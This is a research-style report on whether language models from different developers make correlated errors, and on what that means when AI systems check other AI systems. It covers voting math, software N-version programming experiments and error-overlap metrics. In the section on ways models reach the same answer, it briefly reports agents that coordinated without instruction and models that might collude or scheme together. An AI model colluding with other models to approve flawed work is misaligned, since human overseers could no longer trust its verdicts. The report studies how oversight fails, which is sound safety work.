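# Correlated errors across language models, and whether training diversity makes their errors independent

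## What correlated errors are and why an overseer should care

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Two models have correlated errors when they get the same questions wrong more often than you would expect from their error rates alone. Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4% of questions (20% of 20%). If both are wrong on 12%, their errors are correlated, and an overseer who uses the second model to check the first will catch fewer mistakes than the two error rates suggest.

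Correlated errors matter because people increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI oversight" for using language models to score other models' output and to label the data on which developers train other models. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and a model's mistakes get harder for people to find as the model improves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that developers of the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. It also calls it a core research gap that nobody has verified whether the overseeing systems are aligned, meaning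 that they pursue what their operators intend.

The overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept an AI system's work or advice. For example, an engineer at a bank may have to approve a change that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) has made to the payment software. The change is several thousand lines long, so she cannot read all of it carefully, and she might miss a flaw even if she did. She therefore asks three models from three developers whether the change is safe. Each model is an adviser, meaning that it informs her decision and may have an interest in the outcome, as when its developer also sells the agent under review. Together they form a panel, because each judges the same change separately and she then combines their answers. If all three approve, she will probably approve too. How much their approval should count depends on whether all three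 would have missed the same flaw.

### Why different families should disagree, and why they may not

The engineer went to three developers because she wanted three model families. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a base model or a line of training, and two of its members can be nearly the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also reads images. On questions that both got wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong answer, which fits with Meta having built the image-reading model on the text-only one. Using one to check the other would probably add little.

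Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and picks up most of what it knows. At this point it often behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers by training it further on instructions, on human or AI preferences between answers, and on graded tasks. Dung and Mai (2026) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that, with today's usual methods, the model learns most of its capabilities in pretraining, and the later stages draw out and refine them.

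Each developer makes its own choices at both stages. Training diversity means all the resulting differences between models, in data, architecture (the design of the network), training objective or post-training. People hope that models trained differently will have different gaps, so that one catches what another misses. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, traces this hope to ordinary good practice, such as sending three engineers to check a bridge or putting two pilots in a cockpit. Much AI research relies on the same hope. Kim and colleagues point out that many researchers grade a model's answers with a different model, because models tend to favour their own output, and that others combine several models, expecting a "wisdom of crowds". Until recently hardly anyone had tested at scale whether the available models differ enough to justify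 these practices.

There are good reasons to doubt that models from different developers make independent errors. Developers collect much of the same public text and use similar architectures and post-training methods. Some also use one model's judgements in training another. Some errors would overlap even if developers shared no methods, because some questions mislead almost any reader of the same sources. For example, a popular misconception that appears on thousands of web pages will reach every model that learns from the web.

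In a test of more than 350 models, Kim and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differ. Models from the same company did share somewhat more errors, which gives some support to mixing model families. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and they warn of "a risk of common blind-spots and failure modes" when people rely on AI to oversee AI. A shared blind spot is a kind of question or flaw that all the models the engineer consults tend to miss. If her three advisers all overlook bugs that appear only when two payments arrive at the same instant, a fourth with the same weakness won't help catch them, however good it is at everything else.

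### Three advisers

Suppose the engineer's question has two possible answers, safe or unsafe, and each of the three advisers is right 80% of the time.

If the advisers err independently, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. All three are right in 51.2% and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. If the advisers always err together, all three are wrong in 20% of cases and the majority is right in 80%, which is no better than a single adviser.

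| | Advisers err independently | Advisers always err together |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 100% |
| Right, when all three agree | 98.5% | 80% |

Even with independent errors, a majority vote only cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Independence matters more for how far the engineer can trust a unanimous verdict. With independent advisers, a unanimous verdict is right about 98.5% of the time. The panel splits in 48% of cases, and the engineer knows to check those more carefully, because the majority is then right only 80% of the time, no better than a single adviser. If the advisers always err together, the panel never splits. Whenever one adviser misses a bad case, all three approve it, and she has no signal to recheck the code. As Gradient Institute puts it, correlated failure "can be indistinguishable from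 genuine agreement".

Correlation between errors matters more as the number of checks grows. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, it occurs in one case in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to advisers, although Dung and Mai write about techniques for making AI safe. They tentatively conclude, from theoretical analysis rather than experiment, that many of these techniques share ways of failing.

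Real panels lie somewhere between the two columns of the table. Knowing how often each pair of advisers errs together may not be enough to place a panel between them, because a whole pool can fail at once more often than the pairwise rates suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 frontier models, found this on open-ended tasks.

### Four ways to reach the same answer

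When three advisers return the same verdict, the engineer sees only the verdict. The advisers could have reached it in at least four different ways, which call for different responses.

Language models' errors are correlated when models working alone arrive at the same wrong answer because something in their training or in the question leads them there. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), researchers gave pairs of agents the same task without letting either see the other's output. The agents still failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Replacing one agent with another vendor's model weakened the dependence but did not remove it.

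**Copying** occurs when one model sees another's stated opinion and adopts it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after learning that several peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no options to choose from. In 84% to 89% of these cases, they switched to the peers' answer. The peers were scripted, so these figures measure how easily a model yields, and a real panel of models may exert less pressure.

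A model that copies other models' answers can also keep its own view internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four models and found that agents that had given in to a majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. An overseer who counts such an agent as another vote for the majority is counting an opinion that the agent's internal processing does not clearly support.

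An overseer can largely prevent copying by collecting every answer before any adviser sees another's, but the advisers may still share errors. This is easy to miss because people use "independent" to mean both that answers weren't copied and that their errors are unrelated. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions before any discussion. They specify that answering independently here means "without inter-agent communication, not statistical independence". Their results also show why agreement after a discussion is hard to interpret. On questions where the copies had disagreed, 37% of the answers changed when the researchers asked a copy to reconsider without showing it any peer's answer. Of the answers that did not change then, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the copy saw what its peers had chosen. Of those 960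 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In **deliberate coordination**, models act towards a common result, for instance by approving each other's work whatever its quality. A companion explainer from Gradient Institute describes agents being trained and tested in frontier laboratories that found one another and began working together without explicit instruction, although their developers had meant each to work alone. Dung and Mai list proneness to collusion as a separate way for safety techniques to fail. Coordination usually needs a communication channel or a common aim, so cutting the channel is a sensible response, but it would not remove a blind spot that models share. The two problems may still be connected, since Goel and colleagues suggest that greater similarity between models could make it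 easier for them to cooperate and to scheme together.

Accurate models often agree because most of their answers are correct. Goel and colleagues calculate that two models with independent errors will agree on at least 81% of questions if each is 90% accurate, and on at least 25% if each is 50% accurate. High agreement is therefore not evidence of shared error. To find shared error, researchers have to correct for accuracy or look only at the questions both models got wrong.

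That correction requires an answer key, and if the engineer had one she would not need advisers. She can stop her advisers from copying each other and try to keep them from coordinating, but she still can't tell a correct unanimous verdict from a shared mistake, because she sees three approvals either way. She can use tests on other questions with known answers to estimate how often models like hers go wrong together, and make some judgement about whether her own question resembles those.

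Whether she should trust the panel then depends on several questions. How quickly does an extra opinion lose value as errors overlap more, short of the extreme case in the table? How can researchers measure the overlap without mistaking shared accuracy for shared error, and how often do models from different developers make the same mistake? How do data, architecture and post-training contribute to the overlap, and can anyone make or choose models that err differently? Do models from different families vote or judge better than copies of one model? Does a reviewer or debate opponent from another family find flaws that the first model missed? When a person makes the final decision, does advice from several families improve it? When is mixing families worth the trouble?

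## How shared errors reduce the value of several opinions

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a result, now known as the jury theorem, that supports asking several advisers. Suppose that every juror has the same better-than-half chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and that the jurors err independently. Then a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single juror, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If each adviser is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three advisers, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

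The theorem also implies that if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, enlarging the jury makes the majority verdict less accurate. A panel that is accurate on average can still face questions that mislead most of its members, and on those questions adding members makes a wrong verdict more likely. The value of a panel depends largely on how common such questions are.

### From nine votes to about two

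The error correlation, phi, is a common measure of where a panel falls between independent errors and identical ones. It is the ordinary correlation between two models' records on the same questions, with each wrong answer scored 1 and each right answer scored 0. Phi is 0 when the errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, and 1 when the models always err together. The two models in the report's opening example each err on 20% of questions and err together on 12%. Their phi is 0.5, because 12% is halfway between chance overlap (4%) and complete overlap (20%).

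Phi lets us convert a panel of correlated voters into a smaller panel of independent ones. Suppose k models all err at the same rate e, and every pair has the same phi. One model's record has variance e × (1 − e), which we can call v. The share of the panel that errs on a question is the average of k such records. If the models err independently, the variance of this average is v / k, so it keeps shrinking as the panel grows. If they don't, each pair also contributes a covariance of phi × v, and the variance of the average becomes:

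v × (1 + (k − 1) × phi) / k

A panel of n independent voters would have variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi)

If the error correlation phi is 0, the k votes count as k independent votes, and if it is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number of votes n cannot exceed 1 / phi, no matter how many models are added.

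In one panel of nine language models acting as judges, researchers measured an average phi of 0.39. The denominator is then 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so the nine votes are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three such voters would be worth 1.7, and a hundred would be worth 2.5. No number of them could exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. This suggests that an engineer with three such advisers should look for a different kind of adviser before adding more of the same kind. A fourth adviser whose phi with each of the first three was only 0.1 would raise the total to 2.3 effective votes, while six more of the same kind would raise it only to 2.2.

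The formula describes how much the panel's average varies, which does not determine how accurate the majority is or how likely all the models are to err at once. For example, suppose two panels of nine models each have 2.2 effective votes, because in both panels each model errs on 10% of questions and every pair has a phi of about 0.39. In panel A, all nine models err together on about 4.2% of questions, and on the rest each errs independently about 6% of the time. In panel B, each model has a 45% chance of erring, independently of the others, on 22% of questions, and no model errs on the rest.

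| | Nine independent models | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 0.09% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| All nine wrong | one in a billion | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Right, when all nine agree | almost always | 93% | 99.98% |

Panel A's majority vote is more accurate, but panel B is far safer for an overseer who accepts work whenever every adviser approves it. The effective number of votes is useful for seeing how quickly extra opinions lose value, but it is a poor guide to the rare cases the engineer most needs to know about, in which every adviser misses the same flaw.

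### Why systems built separately still fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. To protect critical systems from bugs, some had separate teams write programs from the same specification and let the programs vote on each output. They called this N-version programming, and they hoped that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, gave a mathematical framework for programs that fail on the same inputs, based on the idea that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

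The same reasoning applies to language models. For any question, consider all the models that developers might train by their usual methods, and let the question's difficulty be the share of those models that would get it wrong. Now pick two of the models at random. Assume conditional independence, which means that once the question is fixed, knowing that one model errs says nothing about whether the other does. On a question with difficulty d, both err with probability d × d. To get the overall chance that both err, we average d × d over all questions, and the average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance:

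chance that both err = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across questions

The two models' errors are independent overall only if every question is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes them err together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even though neither model influenced the other.

Two models' errors can be strongly correlated if the same questions are hard for both. Suppose each model has an error rate of 0.02 on 90% of questions and 0.82 on the other 10%, so it errs on 10% of questions overall. Both models then err on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of questions, against 1% if their errors were independent. If one model gets a question wrong, the chance that the other does too rises from 10% to 68%, because the question is probably one of the hard ones. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, illustrates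 this with two emergency cooling pumps. If one has failed to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

Majority voting hardly helps in this example. One model errs on 10% of questions, a majority of three on 9.3%, and a majority of nine on 9.9%. Each model is more likely to be wrong than right on the hard questions, so by Condorcet's theorem adding models makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. A very large panel would err on all the hard questions, which are a tenth of the total, and on none of the others, so its error rate would also be 10%.

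Littlewood stresses that keeping the teams apart does not remove this effect. Their programs can fail independently on any given input and still have correlated failures across all inputs. The same holds for advisers who never see each other's answers.

This model is hard to fill in with real numbers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it essentially conceptual, because engineers usually have only two or three versions of a program and can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies. The variation is easier to estimate for language models, since researchers can put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of them.

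### When two methods find different questions hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns models drawn from a single population. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that deliberately use different methods, for instance different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each question now has two difficulties, one for method A and one for method B. If one model comes from each method, the chance that both err is:

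(average error rate of A) × (average error rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both methods, and negative when questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is zero, the errors are independent overall. If it is negative, the pair does better than independent models would.

In the same example, suppose instead that method A has trouble with one tenth of the questions and method B with a different tenth. On the 80% of questions outside both tenths, each model errs with probability 0.02. On the other 20%, one errs with probability 0.82 and the other with probability 0.02. They err together on 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.82 × 0.02 = 0.36% of questions, which is below the 1% that independence would give, though each model is as accurate as before. If half of each hard tenth overlaps with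 the other, joint errors rise to 3.6%. If the two tenths overlap only as much as chance would make them, on 1% of all questions, joint errors are exactly 1%.

The formal case for training diversity is that combining models can reduce errors even if each model has questions it often gets wrong, as long as those questions differ between models trained in different ways. The gain is larger when the hard questions overlap less.

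Littlewood says that forcing diversity guarantees a better result than drawing both components from one population, which is the worst case, but the theorem holds only if other things are equal. Often they are not. Suppose method B's models also struggle with method A's hard tenth of questions, and err there 95% of the time, compared with 82% for A's models. An A model and a B model then err together on 7.8% of questions, compared with 6.8% for two A models. A weaker model from another family can therefore be a worse check than a second model from the same family, if it is weak in the same places. Littlewood also thinks negative covariance is unlikely in practice.

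We need data to tell which of the two models describes a panel from three developers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, distinguish teams that work differently by chance from teams told to work differently. Developers who collect much the same public text and train on it in similar ways look more like the first kind. They also separate differences in how people build a system, in the resulting system, and in when it fails. Only differences in when systems fail help the engineer directly, and the other two kinds do not guarantee them.

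### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming was already in use when researchers tested its central assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every agreement as correct. An overseer who accepts whatever her advisers agree on does much the same thing.

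In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

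Of the 27 programs Knight and Leveson tested, six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson computed a test statistic of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

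The faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment suggest why separately written programs can fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson had checked the specification carefully and did not blame it for these mistakes. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. In the preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault appeared at both universities.

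Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it was a small class exercise without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later study of six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and said that its specification had dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also cited a NASA-led experiment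 with 20 programs that rejected independence, and whose research group included one of their critics.

Knight and Leveson seem to me to have the stronger case on the narrow question, since nobody in the dispute produced data showing independent failures. Voting still helped in their experiment, and they did not claim otherwise. A single program failed on average on 0.0007 of inputs, and a group of three that voted failed on 0.00004, about 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one in a million inputs, so it failed more than 30 times as often as designers who assumed independence would have expected.

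The remaining gap is also hard to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. According to the review by Littlewood and colleagues, testers need about 46,000 consecutive failure-free demands to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The same arithmetic would apply to an engineer who wanted to be that confident that her advisers all miss the same flaw no more than once in 10,000 cases.

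Language models have made it easier to test whether separately written programs fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests and checked which of the rest failed on the same inputs. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 72%.

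Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among three achieved almost the same fraction. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24%. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Different models wrote visibly different code, but manual inspection showed that failures that looked different often had the same underlying fault.

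The groups of five from a single model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for the mixed groups, although voting improved the mixed groups more. This is possible because improvement is measured from the accuracy of each group's own members. The stronger models may have supplied more of the single-model groups. A diverse panel gains more from voting but can still be less accurate than a uniform panel of better models.

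### An error floor for panels of language models

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why panels fall short without saying how well a large panel of language models could possibly do. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit. They use a Gaussian copula, a statistical device that keeps each model's own error rate and adds a pattern of dependence between models. For every question, each model has a hidden score with two parts:

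score = √ρ × (part shared by all models) + √(1 − ρ) × (part specific to this model)

Both parts are random draws from a normal distribution, and a model errs when its score falls below a threshold that matches its error rate. The latent correlation ρ sets how much the shared part matters. One can think of the shared part as how easy the question is. As the panel grows, the parts specific to each model cancel out, and the share of models that err depends only on the shared part. A very large majority is therefore wrong on exactly those questions that are hard enough to mislead more than half of the models. If each model's error rate is e, the share of such questions is:

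error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard normal draw falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no way of combining the votes can get below this floor. This is the Eckhardt-Lee mechanism, except that difficulty varies continuously instead of being split into easy and hard questions.

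To estimate ρ, they turned medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false items and gave them to twelve models. The average ρ over all pairs of models was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. These figures are not directly comparable with phi, which measures the same overlap on a different scale. For two models that each err on 20% of questions, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to a phi of about 0.33.

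Suppose the engineer could take a majority vote among an unlimited number of advisers, each right 80% of the time. If all the advisers came from one family, with a ρ of 0.75, the vote would still be wrong about 16.6% of the time. If they all came from different families, with a ρ of 0.45, it would be wrong about 10.5% of the time. Mixing families removes a good part of the error, but a majority vote among just three advisers with truly independent errors would do about as well.

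Turkmen and colleagues measured only small gains from combining models. On the medical items, the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, erred about 17% of the time. A panel of the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%. Choosing five models by a rule that also considered how their answers and errors overlapped, which in practice brought in several families, lowered the rate to 16.3%. On MMLU, the best single model erred on about 15% of items, and the best selected panel, which had six models, erred on 14.1%. Using all 13 models gave 17.1%, worse than the best model alone. They attribute much of this to their method of combining votes, which has to learn how often each pattern of answers occurs with each verdict. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and many of them appear rarely or never in the data.

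The floor depends on simplifying assumptions. The theorem supposes that all models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but the models in the medical test were right on between 66% and 83% of items. The copula still reproduced how many models erred at once on those items, including how rarely nearly all of them got a question wrong, which is reassuring for true-or-false questions. The engineer's question about the payment software also has a yes-or-no answer, but her advisers have to search thousands of lines of code for a flaw before they can answer, which is closer to open-ended work. Given what the study of 67 frontier models found on such tasks, a copula fitted to pairs of models would probably understate how often all her advisers miss the same flaw.

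## Ways of measuring shared errors

Researchers measure shared errors in at least six ways, and the same pair of models can score 0.81 on one measure and 0.32 on another. The measures differ in which questions they include, whether they distinguish one wrong answer from another, and how much agreement they attribute to chance.

To compare the measures, suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions with four options, one of which is right. Each model gets 80 right. Of the 20 questions each gets wrong, 12 are the same, and on 9 of those 12 both models choose the same wrong option.

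| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 (same option on 9) |

### Raw agreement, phi and error consistency

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. A and B agree on 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so their raw agreement is 0.81. Most of this agreement comes from the models' accuracy. If A and B erred independently and chose among the wrong options at random, they would still agree on 64 right answers and about 1.3 wrong ones, for a raw agreement of 0.65.

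Phi removes this effect. If A's error rate is a, B's is b, and both are wrong on a share w of the questions, then:

phi = (w − a × b) / √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

A and B have the same error rates and overlap as the two models in the report's opening example, so their phi is also 0.5. Phi depends only on which questions each model gets right, so it would still be 0.5 if A and B had chosen different wrong options on all 12 shared errors.

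Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), introduced a close relative, error consistency, to find out whether image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures as people. They start from the share of questions on which the two are both right or both wrong, which is 0.84 in the example. Two models with independent errors would reach 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

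error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For A and B this gives 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Error consistency equals phi when the two models are equally accurate and is closer to zero than phi otherwise.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. Suppose B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of the questions and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy. Error consistency then equals the share that B copies. A score of 0.5 means that A and B err together as often as they would if B copied A's result on half the questions.

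This reading fails when the accuracies differ. Suppose a strong adviser errs on 5% of questions and a weak one on 40%, and the weak one errs wherever the strong one does. The weak adviser is useless as a check because it never catches the strong one's mistakes. Yet error consistency is only 0.15 and phi only 0.28, the highest values possible with those error rates. Klein and colleagues also prove that error consistency is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models is perfect. An engineer who picks advisers with low scores could end up with a weak adviser instead of one that makes different mistakes.

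The scores are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With the 100 questions in the example, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. Many reported differences between pairs of models are probably smaller than this uncertainty, so they are weak evidence unless the researchers used thousands of questions.

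### Measures that separate different wrong answers

Phi and error consistency do not distinguish between A and B choosing the same wrong option and choosing different wrong options. The difference matters to an overseer who compares their answers, because she will know to look again only if they disagree.

The simplest measure that separates them is agreement when both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues use for multiple-choice questions:

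agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

For A and B, agreement is 9/12, or 0.75. If models picked wrong options at random, they would match on a third of the four-option questions they both got wrong, because each question has three wrong options. For a question with k options, the chance of a match is 1/(k − 1), and the baseline for a whole test is the average over its questions. Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards, one with a baseline of 1/3 and the other with a baseline of 0.127, where more than 80% of questions had ten options. An agreement of 0.4 would be slightly above chance on the first and about three times chance on the second.

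This measure leaves out how often the models are wrong on the same question. If A and B had both been wrong on only 4 questions and given the same wrong answer on 3 of them, the score would still be 0.75, although each would catch most of the other's mistakes. The measure is also no use for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the payment software is safe, because there is only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong always agree.

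Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, to combine the two kinds of information. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but observed agreement now means giving the same answer, so different wrong answers count as a disagreement. CAPA can also use the probability that each model assigns to every option. The observed agreement on one question is then the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

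observed = average over questions of the sum over options of (A's probability × B's probability)

expected = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p and q are the average probabilities that A and B give to the right option. The second term assumes that each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options.

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. Researchers can then use hard answers, giving the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. For A and B, observed agreement is 0.81 and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.157 / 0.347 = 0.45. It would be 0.19 if A and B had given the same wrong answer on none of their 12 shared errors, and 0.54 if they had done so on all 12. With only two options, CAPA with hard answers equals error consistency.

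Goel and colleagues illustrate the effect of including probabilities with two models that answer two yes-or-no questions. The first model gives its chosen answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the second gives the same answers 0.7 and 0.6, and both are right on the first question and wrong on the second. Error consistency is 1, because the models are right and wrong on the same questions. CAPA is 0.21, because the second model is much less sure. But the same formula gives only 0.09 when I compare the second model with an exact copy of itself. Two hesitant copies would often give different answers if each drew its answers at random from its probabilities, so CAPA scores them as less alike than a hesitant model and a confident one. That makes sense for an overseer who receives randomly drawn answers, but a low CAPA is not by itself evidence that two models learned different things.

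CAPA also gives credit for agreeing on right answers, although it corrects for the amount that accuracy alone would produce. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that someone who adds a second model as a safeguard cares about what happens when a model fails. They therefore leave out the questions that both models get right:

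wrong-answer agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions that at least one model gets wrong

At least one of A and B errs on 8 + 8 + 12 = 28 questions, so the score is 9/28, or 0.32. Both models err on 12 of those 28 questions and choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12, so the score is the product of two rates, 12/28 and 9/12. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the measure mixes these rates, so it can't show whether a high score comes from shared blind spots or from a popular wrong answer. They apply it to five answers per question from each model and compare each of A's answers with each of B's, so a model that picks the popular wrong option three times out of five contributes more than one that picks it once.

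They then correct for chance. The expected score is the chance that both models err when at least one does, assuming independent errors, multiplied by the chance h that two wrong answers match:

expected = a × b / (a + b − a × b) × h

corrected = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For A and B, the first factor is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. If the models choose among wrong options at random, h is 1/3, so the expected score is 0.037 and the corrected score is 0.30.

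| Measure | Calculation | A and B | Independent errors, random wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 81/100 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Phi | 0.08/0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Error consistency | 0.16/0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 9/12 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.157/0.347 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Wrong-answer agreement, uncorrected | 9/28 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Wrong-answer agreement, corrected | 0.284/0.963 | 0.30 | 0 |

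The choice among the corrected measures often matters less than the table suggests. Tieman and Markou ranked the same pairs of models by CAPA and by their own measure on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the two corrected scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98.

### When one wrong option attracts most models

A distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart. Models that get it wrong will mostly choose Sydney, as people do. If three quarters of them choose Sydney and the rest split evenly between Perth and Hobart, two models that both err will give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, even if their developers share nothing and neither model has seen the other's output.

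Under the baseline of 1/3, most of that would count as similarity. If A and B chose their wrong options at random, they would match on 9 or more of their 12 shared errors about 0.4% of the time. If every question had a wrong option as attractive as Sydney, they would do so about 23% of the time. The same result therefore looks like strong evidence of a special similarity between A and B under the first baseline, but like an ordinary coincidence under the second.

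*ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test about proverbs in several languages, reports the share of wrong answers that fall on each question's most popular wrong option. This share was above 0.50 even in Amharic, where the models scored close to chance. *ADAGE* compares it with 0.33, the share each of the three wrong options would get if the answers were spread evenly. But the most popular option gets more than a third by luck alone. If ten models err and choose among the wrong options at random, it gets 49% of their answers on average, and if only three err, it gets 63%. The comparison with 0.33 therefore makes convergence look stronger than it is.

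Models' answers can also match because the models favour the same position in the list of options. In *ADAGE*, one very small model, Gemma 3 270M, chose option D in 89.6% of cases. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on a single small model. Researchers can reduce this problem by rotating the options and counting a question as right only if the model gets it right in every order.

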